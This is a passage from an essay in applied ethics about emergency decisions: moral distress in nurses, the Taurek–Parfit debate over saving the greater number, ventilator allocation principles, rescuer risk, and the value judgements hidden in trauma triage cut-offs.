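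The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) supports this narrower version. According to the entry, people can often decide well without moral reasoning, by acting on what they perceive or as they have been trained, but perception is an inadequate guide when moral considerations conflict. One example is a medical researcher who could care for one sick person only by delaying work that would help many future patients. The entry also states that it may be a mistake to reason at all in a pressing emergency. A conflict may therefore call for moral judgement that the person facing it has no time to exercise.

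### What distresses emergency staff

If conflicts between obligations leave a remainder, we might expect the people who face them at work to feel it. In 1984 Andrew Jameton coined the term "moral distress" for what a nurse experiences when she knows the right thing to do but institutional barriers stop her from doing it. *When Ethics Hurts* (Walters, Murray and Young, 2026) reviews 12 studies of moral distress in emergency department nurses, published between 2015 and 2025. Five came from the United States, three from Iran, two from Turkey, and one each from Spain and China.

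Jameton's nurse knows what she ought to do, but somebody or something prevents her from doing it, so she does not face a dilemma. Later writers widened "moral distress" to include cases where the right action is uncertain or disputed. Two other terms describe longer-lasting effects. "Moral injury", as Litz and colleagues defined it in 2009, can follow from committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". "Moral residue", in the nursing literature, is an emotional burden that lingers after repeated distress. It differs from the philosophers' moral remainder, which can include a debt that the person does not feel.

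End-of-life care and treatment that nurses considered futile were among the most frequent triggers in the review. In an Iranian study of 203 nurses, the most severe distress came from starting life-saving interventions that seemed futile. Nurses also reported distress when staff resuscitated patients who had documented their refusal. This is the situation in the changed version of case A, where the husband arrives with a document. Other triggers included unsafe staffing, colleagues they thought incompetent, doctors' orders they thought unnecessary, and care that reduced a patient to a diagnosis or a body part.

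Many of these triggers involve conflicting obligations. A nurse who helps to resuscitate a patient against his recorded wishes has a duty to respect those wishes and a conflicting duty to the team. Unsafe staffing is different, because people can see that a department needs more nurses without having to choose between two duties.

The review's findings on triage fit the view less well. Nurses in crowded departments felt distress because caring for the critically ill meant giving less to everyone else. Walters and colleagues attribute this distress to the continuing shortage, which limited the care nurses could give after triage, rather than to the act of prioritising. They add that none of the 12 studies mentioned triage itself as a source of moral distress. If conflict between patients' needs caused the distress, we would expect nurses to feel it during triage, when they rank those needs.

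This evidence is thin. The point about crowding rests on interviews with 15 American nurses, and the rest of the evidence is an absence of reports. Most of the studies used standard questionnaires, the oldest of which was written for intensive care, so nurses had little chance to report distress about triage unless the questions covered it. Nine of the 12 studies collected data before COVID-19. These nurses were mostly deciding who waits, so the finding does not conflict with the distress that Iserson and Moskop describe among people who put patients in the expectant category. The finding may not apply to paramedics at a mass-casualty scene or to fire commanders, whom the review did not cover.

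### Whether distress shows that something is owed

A person can feel guilty without having done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Terrance McConnell's example of Bill, a driver who kills a seven-year-old boy who sledges under his car. Bill could not have seen the boy, and he was driving within the speed limit with the right of way. He still feels something like remorse, and most people would find it strange if he calmly said he owed the parents nothing. One explanation from moral psychology is that such emotions are automatic responses to any act that would normally be wrong, even when it is justified. A firefighter who makes no mistake but reaches a child too late could feel the same way.

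Distress also varies with the person. Among 230 Iranian emergency nurses, moral distress was higher in those with more anxiety about their own health and lower in those who tolerated distress better. Several studies in the review linked greater age or experience with less distress, although two found no such difference. Experienced nurses owe their patients as much as new ones do, but they may have learned to cope, or they may have become hardened, as some nurses interviewed in another study said they had. A lack of distress therefore doesn't prove that a decision was clean.

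Distress is still useful if it prompts someone to check whether they can name a person who is owed something and say what it is. When staff resuscitate a man who had refused resuscitation in writing, they override his refusal, even if every nurse in the room feels fine. A nurse who is distressed because a treatment seems futile may be right that it only prolongs dying, or she may be wrong about the patient's chances.

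Shortage complicates the test because the person who feels the distress may not be the one who owes anything. A nurse who leaves an old woman in pain on a trolley to help a patient in cardiac arrest has probably made the right choice, but the old woman has still received less care than she was due. If this happens every night because the department has too few nurses, the failure lies mainly with whoever decides how many to employ. Walters and colleagues therefore recommend safer staffing and a better mix of skills at busy times, and warn against relying on nurses' individual resilience.

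## Competing claims of people who cannot all be saved

The old woman on the trolley had a claim to pain relief. A claim is a reason to help a particular person, and it remains even when other people's needs outweigh it. Some philosophers would say that competing claims are what make a decision morally sensitive, because helping one person then means failing another who also has a claim.

Their view has an advantage in case B because it applies even if the doctor has no conflicting obligations. Unlike in case A, two patients still have competing claims to the ventilator, and whoever doesn't get it will die. That patient, or his family, can reasonably expect to be told why the other patient got it.

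Most people would say that a rescuer who can reach either five people or one should go to the five, because that saves more people. Philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about whether that is a good reason, and why.

### Taurek's case against counting

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) borrows an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, whom Taurek calls David, needs the whole supply, and the other five each need a fifth of it. The usual view is that the drug's owner should give it to the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

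Taurek replies by asking, "Worse for whom?" Suppose the drug belongs to David. His own death would be worse for him than the deaths of five strangers, and none of them has a claim on his drug, so he does nothing wrong by taking it. Taurek infers that another owner who likes David may also give it to him. A personal liking is too slight to override a duty to save five lives, so Taurek concludes that there was no such duty, even for an owner who knows none of the six.

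Taurek also denies that losses add up across people. Someone who can carry either five objects or one out of a fire, all equally valuable to him, will take the five because together they are worth more to him. But Taurek thinks a person's death matters chiefly because of what that person loses. When the choice is between saving five people and saving one, none of the six stands to lose more than their own life, just as nobody in a crowd of people with mild headaches has a migraine. An owner who cares equally about all six could therefore toss a coin to give each of them an even chance. Taurek would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

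Tossing a coin sounds absurd as advice to an ambulance service, and Taurek does not quite recommend it for one. He imagines a volcanic island with many people stranded at the north end and a handful at the south. A Coast Guard captain has the only rescue ship. He may well have a duty to sail north, because the ship is not his own and everyone on the island has an equal claim to its use. Before knowing where they would be, they could all agree to a policy of saving the larger group, since it gives each of them the best chance of rescue. If six people are each equally likely to be the one stranded alone, each has a 5/6 chance of rescue under that policy and a 1/2 chance if the captain tosses a coin. They can agree to the policy without accepting that their own death would matter less than the deaths of five others.

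But the justification depends on people not knowing where they will be. If most of the islanders live in the north, the southerners know that an equal payment towards the ship buys them less protection. Taurek thinks they could fairly ask for a different policy, a lower payment or other compensation. People in a remote valley could make the same complaint about a rescue helicopter that always flies to the nearest town first.

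### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, accepts that David may save himself but denies that this shows what other people may do. Most of us think a person may give some priority to his own life and limbs. Parfit calls such permissions agent-relative, because they belong to the person who would bear the loss. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander who would lose nothing either way has no such excuse for saving the man's arm instead.

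Taurek, by contrast, thinks the bystander may save the arm instead of the stranger's life, provided he has no special obligation to the stranger. Doctors and paramedics do have special obligations, so Taurek is not saying they should treat arms before lives. Still, few people would accept his conclusion even about a bystander, and this counts heavily against his argument.

Parfit sees nothing mysterious in adding up different people's suffering. He argues that fifty headaches in one person's life could be worse than a single migraine, and that fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty, although nobody feels the total. He also thinks that saving the larger group expresses equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

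The point about permissions seems decisive against Taurek's argument from David's ownership of the drug. The point about adding is less decisive, because although Parfit shows that a sum of suffering makes sense, Taurek could agree that five deaths involve more loss than one and still deny that David has to accept the total as a reason.

### Whether an extra person breaks the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group in a way that David could accept, by comparing people's claims one at a time. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) explains their argument with three people. Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were ill, the rescuer would be free to save either. Kamm and Scanlon argue that if this were still true once Christine was ill too, her presence would make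 no difference, which is unfair to her because her life matters as much as theirs. They conclude that Alan's claim balances Bob's, and Christine's breaks the tie in favor of saving her and Bob.

Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer may choose either side, because he may now save her, and must save her if he saves Bob. If a fourth person, Diane, joined Bob and Christine, Kamm and Scanlon would still tell the rescuer to save the larger group, yet nobody would conclude that Diane counts for nothing.

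Doggett also challenges defenders of the tie-break with a case in which the extra claim is small. Fred and George are dying, and the rescuer can save only one of them. George needs slightly less medicine than Fred, and the leftover medicine would save Helga's finger. If any additional claim breaks a tie, the rescuer must let Fred die for the sake of a finger. Doggett thinks the rescuer may still save Fred, and Kamm agrees, because letting such a small benefit decide would not show Fred enough respect. If Helga were about to lose her legs, it would seem more plausible that the rescuer should save George and her legs. Defenders of the tie-break therefore need to say how large a loss must be to count, and Doggett doubts that they can do this without assuming the verdicts they want to explain.

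Doctors could face a version of this problem in case B. If one patient needed a little less of a scarce drug, and the leftover drug would save a third patient's finger, hardly anyone would think this should decide who got the ventilator.

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, makes the more basic objection that the tie-break adds claims together after all. Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, and it decides the matter only because Bob's claim is already on the same side. This objection matters a great deal to Scanlon's theory because he wanted to justify principles to each individual, without appealing to what a group would gain. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, defends other parts of Scanlon's approach but agrees with Otsuka about this kind of case. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's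 admission in 2002 that the part of his book on this question seemed to him the least satisfactory.

Iwao Hirose, whose argument Brooks also discusses, tried to avoid adding claims by comparing three outcomes:

1. Saving only Alan is as good as saving only Bob, since their claims are equal.
2. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Christine and worse for nobody.
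3. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Alan.

Brooks objects that the rescuer cannot choose to save only Bob, so that outcome has no place in the argument. This is not a strong objection, because people can compare outcomes they cannot bring about. Step 1 is more doubtful, because the two outcomes may be impossible to rank rather than equal, like the fire commander's options. In that case, saving Bob and Christine need not be better than saving Alan.

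People who refuse to add claims together also face a problem. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka considers a "numbers sceptic" who compares claims only in pairs and helps whoever has more to lose. The sceptic has three pills and four patients who cannot move their arms or legs. For each of the first three patients, one pill would restore both arms and more pills would do nothing further. The fourth patient would regain one arm with one pill, both arms with two, and both arms and a leg with three.

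| Option | Pills for the first three patients | Pills for the fourth | Limbs the fourth regains |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | One each | None | None |
| ii | One each for two of them | One | One |
| iii | One for one of them | Two | Two |
| iv | None | Three | Three |

At each step down the table, one patient loses two limbs and the fourth gains one, so the sceptic prefers i to ii, ii to iii, and iii to iv. But when she compares iv directly with i, the fourth patient would gain three limbs under iv, while each of the others would gain only two under i. If she cannot add the others' claims together, his is the strongest and she has to prefer iv to i, so whichever option she chooses, she prefers another.

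Taurek can avoid this circularity because he never accepted that a rescuer must help whoever has more to lose. Triage officers do rank patients by how much each stands to lose, so if they also refused to consider how many patients they could save, a shortage could leave them with no consistent order of priority.

### Five against one under three rules

The owner of the drug in Taurek's case could toss a coin, which gives David and the group of five equal chances, or hold a weighted lottery. The lottery gives each of the six people one ticket, and the owner saves whoever wins. If one of the five wins, the other four survive too, because each of them needs only a fifth of the supply. The five therefore have a 5/6 chance of survival and David has 1/6.

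| Rule | Chance for each of the five | Chance for David | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | Certain | None | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2 × 5) + (1/2 × 1) = 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | (5/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 1) = about 4.33 |

Saving the greater number protects the most lives but gives David no chance. Tossing a coin gives everyone the same chance, but on average two more people die than if the greater number are always saved. The weighted lottery gives David a one-in-six chance, which is lower than everyone else's, and if he wins, the other five die. On average, it results in two-thirds of a death more than always saving the greater number.

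The two lotteries differ more as the larger group grows. With fifty people against one, the coin loses 24.5 lives on average compared with always saving the fifty, while the weighted lottery loses slightly less than one. With a single person on the other side, the weighted lottery's average loss stays below one life however large the group is. This makes it much easier to defend than the coin.

In the passage that Doggett quotes, Scanlon rejects the lottery because the rescuer has already given David's life its full weight by comparing it with the others. He argues that saving the two or the five is therefore not unfair to David, and that there is no need to draw lots. Parfit grants that there is something unfair about David's position, but considers this bad luck, which a lottery could only transfer to other people.

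John Broome, by contrast, holds that fairness requires people to receive goods in proportion to the strength of their claims. When a good cannot be divided, equal chances are the nearest substitute for equal shares. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the rescuer should save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs fairness.

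Broome's account also explains why fairness cannot be all that matters. In remarks quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he says that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. An owner who threw the drug away would therefore be perfectly fair to all six people, but would save none of them.

If the good of saving more lives must be weighed against fairness, fairness may sometimes outweigh it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* gives the example of a choice between saving a million people and saving a million and one, where tossing a coin might be right even though the numbers count. On average, the coin toss would save half a life fewer than choosing the larger group, but it would give the million people in the smaller group an even chance instead of none. This compromise, like Broome's position, seems better than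 either extreme, but it gives no formula for how large the difference must be before a rescuer should save the larger group without tossing a coin.

### Which of two patients gets the ventilator

Case B has one patient on each side, so hospitals cannot decide it by counting lives and need some other principle. In 2009 the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel sorted the main principles into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, producing the most benefit, and promoting or rewarding usefulness to society. They concluded that no single principle was enough.

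To see how the principles conflict, we can add invented details to case B. One patient is a 66-year-old intensive care nurse with a severe asthma attack. She will die within minutes without the ventilator. With it she has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, would need it for two days, and could then expect to live another 15 years. The other is a 30-year-old van driver with pneumonia. He could last several hours without the ventilator. With it he has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, would need it for two weeks, and could then expect to live another 50 years.

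| Principle | Who gets the ventilator | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives | The nurse | 80 per cent against 60 per cent |
| Most life-years | The driver | 0.6 × 50 = 30 years, against 0.8 × 15 = 12 |
| Worst off, meaning sickest now | The nurse | She is closer to death |
| Youngest first | The driver | He is 36 years younger |
| First come, first served | No answer | They arrived together |
| Usefulness to others | The nurse | She can care for other patients, if she recovers in time |
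| Lottery | Either | Each has an even chance |

A doctor could know every fact in this example and still not know what to do. Counting how many principles favour each patient would not give her an answer either, because adding a principle to the list could change the result.

Saving the most lives is the least controversial principle, but what it recommends depends on whom the doctor counts. Over two weeks, the ventilator could serve either the driver alone or up to seven patients like the nurse. If the department expects more patients with asthma, the case for giving the nurse the ventilator is stronger, although none of those patients has arrived yet.

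Counting life-years makes the driver's claim two and a half times as strong as the nurse's. This accounts for how much each would lose by dying, but it also favours people who were healthier to begin with. The survival scores that doctors use can also be biased against disabled people and some racial groups.

Doctors usually use "worst off" to mean the sickest patient in the room, but Parfit argues that we should judge who is worst off by comparing whole lives, including suffering that is already over. The driver would then be worse off because he would die at 30, and the principle would support the same choice as youngest first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel propose a "complete lives" system that gives priority to younger people who have not yet had a full life and also takes account of prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and usefulness. It would probably favour the driver.

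First come, first served favours people who live near the hospital or own a car, even though the rule looks neutral. It has more appeal when one patient is already on the only available ventilator, since a doctor would have to disconnect him to help someone who arrived later.

Triage has long taken people's usefulness into account, as in the wartime use of penicillin. Giving priority to useful people makes most sense when they will save others during the same emergency, but a nurse who has just come off a ventilator may not be back at work in time. Taurek objects to a policy of rescuing researchers and managers first because it does not show equal concern for everyone, and he thinks the southern islanders could make the same objection to rescuing the larger group. Parfit replies that the policies differ because only the first gives some people's lives extra weight. Peterson, in *The moral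 importance of selecting people randomly*, criticises several governments' plans for pandemic flu vaccine on similar grounds to Taurek's, for putting too much weight on a person's ability to contribute to society. He would prefer a lottery, and he argues for it from the premise that only outcomes matter, so someone can favour lotteries and still think that the number of people saved matters.

A lottery is easiest to defend when the patients' claims are equal, as they are in the original version of case B. Neither patient loses anything by it, and it keeps the doctor from favouring the one who is better dressed or nearer the door. When the patients differ as much as the nurse and the driver do, a doctor who draws lots would have to defend her judgment that neither the difference in their chances nor the difference in their ages is important enough to guide the choice, though she might be right.

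### The rule of rescue and the risks rescuers must take

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the strong urge to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, with little regard for cost. Most fire services would rescue a stranded climber rather than spend the same money on smoke alarms for 1,000 people, even if the alarms would prevent two deaths in the coming year.

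If claims depend on risk, the climber's is far stronger than that of any of the 1,000 people, because he faces almost certain death and each of them faces an extra risk of only 1 in 500. But two of those people will die, and each will lose as much as he would, even though nobody yet knows who they are. Defenders of the rule can add that leaving a man to die in plain sight would weaken everyone's trust that help will come. That is a good reason to give visible victims some priority, but not to ignore the other deaths entirely.

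The victim in case C is also someone in plain danger, but the firefighters the rescue would endanger are just as identifiable. Suppose again that the rescue has a 50 per cent chance of saving the victim and a 5 per cent chance of killing the whole crew. Each firefighter then faces a 5 per cent risk of death, so if we compare claims one at a time, the victim's is ten times as strong as any firefighter's, however large the crew.

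Sending in four firefighters would save more lives on average than it would lose, but sending in twelve at the same individual risk would lose an average of 0.6 lives to save 0.5. A commander who adds up expected deaths would therefore send in four but not twelve, while one who compares claims in pairs would send in either crew.

Neither method accounts for the risk to the firefighters' own lives. Brooks observes that if a rescuer might drown, saving other people may be praiseworthy without being a duty. Parfit's agent-relative permissions explain why, since they allow a person to give his own life some priority over a stranger's. A firefighter accepts more danger than a passer-by when he takes the job, but it is hard to believe that he agrees to every rescue with a positive expected gain.

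The commander's position is more awkward because he stays outside. Taurek holds that someone with no special obligations may side with the firefighters, just as the firefighters may put their own safety first. Parfit holds that their permission to protect themselves does not pass to the commander, so he needs his own reason for holding them back. His responsibility for their safety gives him one, but as the head of a public rescue team he also owes something to the victim.

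Taurek's example of the captain suggests that the public and the fire service could agree beforehand on how much risk crews should take. But firefighters, like the southern islanders, would know which side of the bargain they would be on. A policy of saving the most lives would not serve them as well as the public, so they could fairly ask for something in return, such as better equipment, better pay or a firm upper limit on risk. Parfit answers the islanders' problem in a similar way, arguing that if David can expect no benefit from a rescue service, the five should pay his share.

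Asking for volunteers would let the people whose lives are at risk choose for themselves. But a firefighter may find it very hard to refuse in front of colleagues, and a commander who knows this cannot treat the volunteers' agreement as settling whether to send them.

### Claims that have to wait

Claims also compete when nobody's life is in danger. When a nurse in a busy emergency department sends a woman with chest pain in before a man with a broken wrist, she puts one claim above the other, and she may do this fifty times in a shift. If every such choice were morally sensitive, the view would be almost as broad as the one based on other people's welfare.

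A defender can reply that the man's claim is only postponed, while the patient who does not get the ventilator in case B loses everything he had a claim to.

Whether delaying help amounts to refusing it depends on what the person needs and how long they can safely wait. For someone in cardiac arrest, a ten-minute wait is effectively a refusal. Someone with a broken wrist can usually wait an hour without lasting harm, but later treatment cannot undo the pain of that hour. Similarly, an old woman left on a trolley all night will eventually get pain relief, but only after a night in pain. The nurse therefore has to ask what each patient will have permanently lost by the time help arrives.

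A decision that involves a permanent loss does not always need fresh judgement. A lifeboat crew that can reach either five people or one will almost always go to the five, and most crews would not need to deliberate. The person they leave behind still has a claim to rescue, and his family should hear why the crew did not save him, but the crew can follow a rule that nearly everyone accepts. Case B is harder because competent, well-informed doctors could rank the nurse and the driver differently, and each doctor could give an honest reason to the patient who was not chosen.

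## Value judgements inside routine protocols

A lifeboat crew can sail towards the larger group without deliberating because somebody has already chosen the rule. On the fourth view, no decision is morally neutral, and what emergency staff do seems routine only because people made the moral choice earlier and the staff no longer notice it.

Even case A involves a value judgement. The responder gives CPR to a woman who cannot say whether she wants it, and some people in her position would refuse it if they could. Whoever wrote the rule had to compare the harm of resuscitating someone who would have refused with the harm of letting someone die who wanted to live. Almost everyone thinks the second harm is far worse, so the responder never has to weigh the two.

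### The argument from inductive risk

The main philosophical argument for this view began as an argument about science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should demand more certainty than an inspector checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner meant "bad" in the ordinary ethical sense, so he concluded that scientists make value judgements when they accept hypotheses, not only when they choose what to study.

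The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also run this risk when they choose their methods and classify what they observe. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats that had received dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven experts had a new classification system but still settled disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless would miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while calling every one cancerous would raise false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation.

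When a man's chest pain could be either a heart attack or indigestion, a triage nurse has to put him in one category or the other, and she can be wrong either way.

Rudner considered the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is, leaving others to decide whether that is probable enough. He replied that anyone who reports a probability of 0.3 has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. This is the weakest part of his argument, since people can be fairly confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about their confidence. Douglas has a better reply. Scientists settle many borderline questions, such as how to classify a slide, before anyone else sees the results, so nobody else can weigh the possible mistakes.

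The objection has little force in an emergency, whatever its merits in a laboratory. A dispatcher cannot only estimate a probability, because she must decide whether to send a team.

### Working out a triage cut-off

Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a probability *p* that a caller is severely injured. Count the harm of sending a trauma team that was not needed as 1, and the harm of failing to send one to a severely injured person as *k*. Correct decisions do no harm. If she sends the team, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × 1. If she does not, it is *p* × *k*. She should send the team when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as:

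*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

| How many times worse a missed case is (*k*) | Send help when the probability exceeds | A caller with a 10 per cent chance of severe injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Do not send |
| 4 | 0.20 | Do not send |
| 19 | 0.05 | Send |
| 99 | 0.01 | Send |

If 1,000 callers each have a 10 per cent chance of severe injury, sending no teams would miss about 100 severe cases, and sending a team to everyone would mean about 900 wasted journeys. Let *k* be the number of wasted journeys that are as bad as one missed case. If *k* is 4, the missed cases count for 400, which is less than 900, so the dispatcher should hold the teams back. If *k* is 19, they count for 1,900, so she should send them. Two doctors who agree on every medical fact about these callers could therefore give opposite advice without either making a medical mistake.

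Medical facts do bear on *k*. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites research in which the death rate was 30 per cent among patients who qualified for a full trauma team but did not get one, compared with 21 per cent among correctly triaged patients. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The German hospital missed only a few such patients, and none of them died.

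Needless call-outs can also do harm. Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner (2026), in *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, cite a study in which heart patients had more cardiovascular complications over the next 30 days if they arrived while a trauma team was at work. They also report that about 82 per cent of Norwegian patients met by a trauma team had a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation. A planner could use such findings to estimate how many deaths, complications and scans each cut-off would cause. She would still have to decide how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one death, which no further study could settle.

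The calculation can also be reversed, since any cut-off implies a value for *k*. According to Buljo and colleagues, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use a threshold of 20 per cent for triage criteria based on how an injury happened. At least a fifth of the patients who meet such a criterion should turn out to be severely injured. Anyone who applies that threshold acts roughly as if a missed case were four times as bad as a needless call-out, even if they never made that comparison. The figure of four is approximate because 20 per cent is an average across everyone who meets the criterion, and some of them are at much higher risk than others.

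### Targets for undertriage and overtriage

Trauma services call the two kinds of mistake undertriage and overtriage. In the Norwegian study, undertriage is the share of severely injured patients who do not meet the criteria, and overtriage is the share of patients meeting the criteria who are not severely injured. Several organisations have published limits for both.

| Who set the target | Undertriage | Overtriage |
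|---|---|---|
| American College of Surgeons, 2006 | Below 5–10% | 30–50% |
| American College of Surgeons, 2014 | Below 5% | Below 25–35% |
| Norwegian national trauma plan | Below 5% | Below 50% |
| Designers of an AI system that advises patients on symptoms | Below 5% for urgent cases, 15% for others | Below 30% |

*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss study, and *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* both report the college's change in 2014. Other papers report the college's limit for overtriage differently, as 25 to 30 per cent in *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* and up to 50 per cent in *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* explains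 that the AI's designers set their own limits because no authoritative consensus existed for that kind of system. They based the 5 per cent limit partly on the surgeons' figure for trauma.

These organisations largely agree on how many missed cases are acceptable but disagree on how many needless call-outs are. *k* cannot be inferred from a pair of targets, because the number of needless call-outs needed to bring undertriage below 5 per cent depends on how well the criteria pick out severe injuries. As Douglas points out about laboratory tests, moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better test. A service that misses too many patients and sends too many teams needlessly cannot meet both targets by adjusting its cut-off.

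Buljo and colleagues studied 2,508 patients at a Norwegian trauma centre between 2017 and 2021. The national triage criteria missed 44 of the 384 severely injured patients (11.5 per cent undertriage). Of the 1,802 patients who met the criteria, 1,462 were not severely injured (81.1 per cent overtriage). A review of 21 studies, cited in the Field Triage Decision Scheme paper, found undertriage ranging from 1 to 71.9 per cent and overtriage from 19 to 79 per cent.

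These percentages depend on how researchers choose to define their terms. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* defines overtriage as the share of patients without a serious problem whom a test wrongly flags. By that definition, the Norwegian figure falls from 81 to 69 per cent (1,462 of 2,124), although staff treated patients no differently. "Severely injured" means a score above 15 on an injury scale that runs to 75, which staff can calculate only after the event. Researchers chose this cut-off because a large study had linked such scores with a 10 per cent death rate.

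### What one protocol implies

Under the Norwegian plan, crews can call a trauma team of at least seven people because of a patient's vital signs, visible injuries or type of accident. "Patient factors", such as being over 60 or taking blood thinners, are not meant to trigger a call-out by themselves. The study's figures show how large *k* would have to be to justify a team for each of three groups of patients who met neither the vital-sign nor the injury criteria.

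| Why the patient might need a team | Patients | Severely injured | Needless call-outs for each severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from a height | 76 | 7 (9.2%) | About 10 |
| Vehicle accident, including pedestrians and cyclists | 257 | 2 (0.8%) | About 128 |
| Patient factors only | 256 | 33 (12.9%) | About 7 |

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless call-out, teams should go to falls and to patients with risk factors, but not to vehicle accidents. If it is only four times as bad, teams should go to none of the three groups. No single ratio justifies the actual plan, under which crews call a team for vehicle accidents but not for patient factors, even though patients with risk factors were about 16 times as likely to be severely injured as those in vehicle accidents. If patient factors alone had been enough to call a team, undertriage would have fallen from 11.5 to 2.9 per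 cent, within the national target, and overtriage would have risen by less than one percentage point.

Most of the patients whom the plan missed were over 60. The hospital's registry leaves out some older people with minor injuries, so the 12.9 per cent may be too high. Buljo and colleagues say that many older patients with head injuries from low falls are unsuitable for intervention, so a trauma team might do little for them. That could be a good reason to treat them differently, but doing so means treating a missed severe injury as less serious when the patient is old. A paramedic who follows the criteria in order would not know that she was acting on that judgement.

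The Swiss study allows a similar calculation for changes to the call-out criteria. Crews there were supposed to call a team if a patient scored below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). Lowering the cut-off to 9 would have avoided 28 needless call-outs and missed nine additional severe cases. Dropping the criterion that covered all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 needless call-outs and missed eight additional severe cases. Lowering the cut-off is therefore an improvement only if missing a severe case is less than about three times as bad as a needless call-out. For dropping the passenger criterion, the limit is about 32 times.

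### Values in "likelihood of survival"

Cordeiro-Rodrigues (2022), in *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions*, argues that ranking patients by their likelihood of survival when ventilators are short depends on a value judgement, not a medical finding, that living more is better than living less. Many people favour this criterion because it seems purely medical. He also argues that poverty and racism make some people less likely to survive by limiting their access to good food and health care. A hospital that gives priority to the patients most likely to survive will then favour people who were already better off, even if none of its staff is prejudiced.

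He concludes that hospitals might as well consider a patient's social value, and suggests that people convicted of serious crimes could have lower priority. This does not follow, because even if every criterion contains a value judgement, some are much easier to defend than others. A patient can more readily accept a decision made to save as many people as possible than one made because the hospital thought the patient was worth less.

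Stramondo, in *Disability, Likelihood of Survival, and Inefficiency Amidst Pandemic*, defends likelihood of survival as a criterion, but not every use of it. He does not think it is inherently biased against disabled people, since some disabilities come with conditions that make survival less likely. He worries that doctors will treat the disability itself as evidence of a low chance of survival. He describes a patient with cystic fibrosis, a disease that often damages the lungs, whose breathing tests were better than those of most people without it. A rule against ventilating anyone with cystic fibrosis would exclude this patient for no medical reason. Stramondo therefore wants doctors to assess each patient individually, and suggests that hospitals review any decision to deny a patient treatment they would normally have received.

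Stramondo also objects to giving patients lower priority because they need more treatment to survive. In his view, a ventilator is wasted if the patient dies anyway, but using one for two weeks to save a patient is inefficient rather than wasteful. He accepts that ignoring this inefficiency will mean saving fewer people. Hospitals still have to decide whether length of treatment should affect priority, and a medical estimate of expected days on a ventilator cannot settle that question.

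Organ-failure scores, which doctors use to predict survival, can introduce another kind of bias. A doctor gives a patient points for how badly the lungs, kidneys and other organs are working, and a higher total predicts a higher risk of death. But the same total may not mean the same risk for everyone. Suppose a certain total predicts a 40 per cent risk of death, and 40 out of 100 patients with that total die in one racial group but only 30 out of 100 in another. A hospital that gave low priority to anyone with a predicted risk above 35 per cent would wrongly give low priority to all 100 patients in the second group.

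Statisticians could correct this by adjusting the score, but an accurate score would not answer Cordeiro-Rodrigues's objection. If people in one group are more likely to die because they have had worse health care all their lives, an accurate score will still put them further back in the queue. Whether the hospital should compensate for that is a question about fairness.

### How dispatchers choose which calls to open

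Emergency staff may also make value judgements in steps that hardly seem like decisions. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied the people who send specialist critical care teams to patients across Wales. A researcher spent more than 50 hours in their workplace and made structured records of another 22 hours of work. A clinician and an allocator, working 12-hour shifts, watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to about 15.

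Staff usually screen calls in three steps. They read one line of text about each call and decide whether to open it for more detail. If the details look serious, they may listen in to the call or speak to someone at the scene. The clinician then decides whether to send a team. Staff open more than half of the calls, but they get the fullest information on fewer than 2 per cent.

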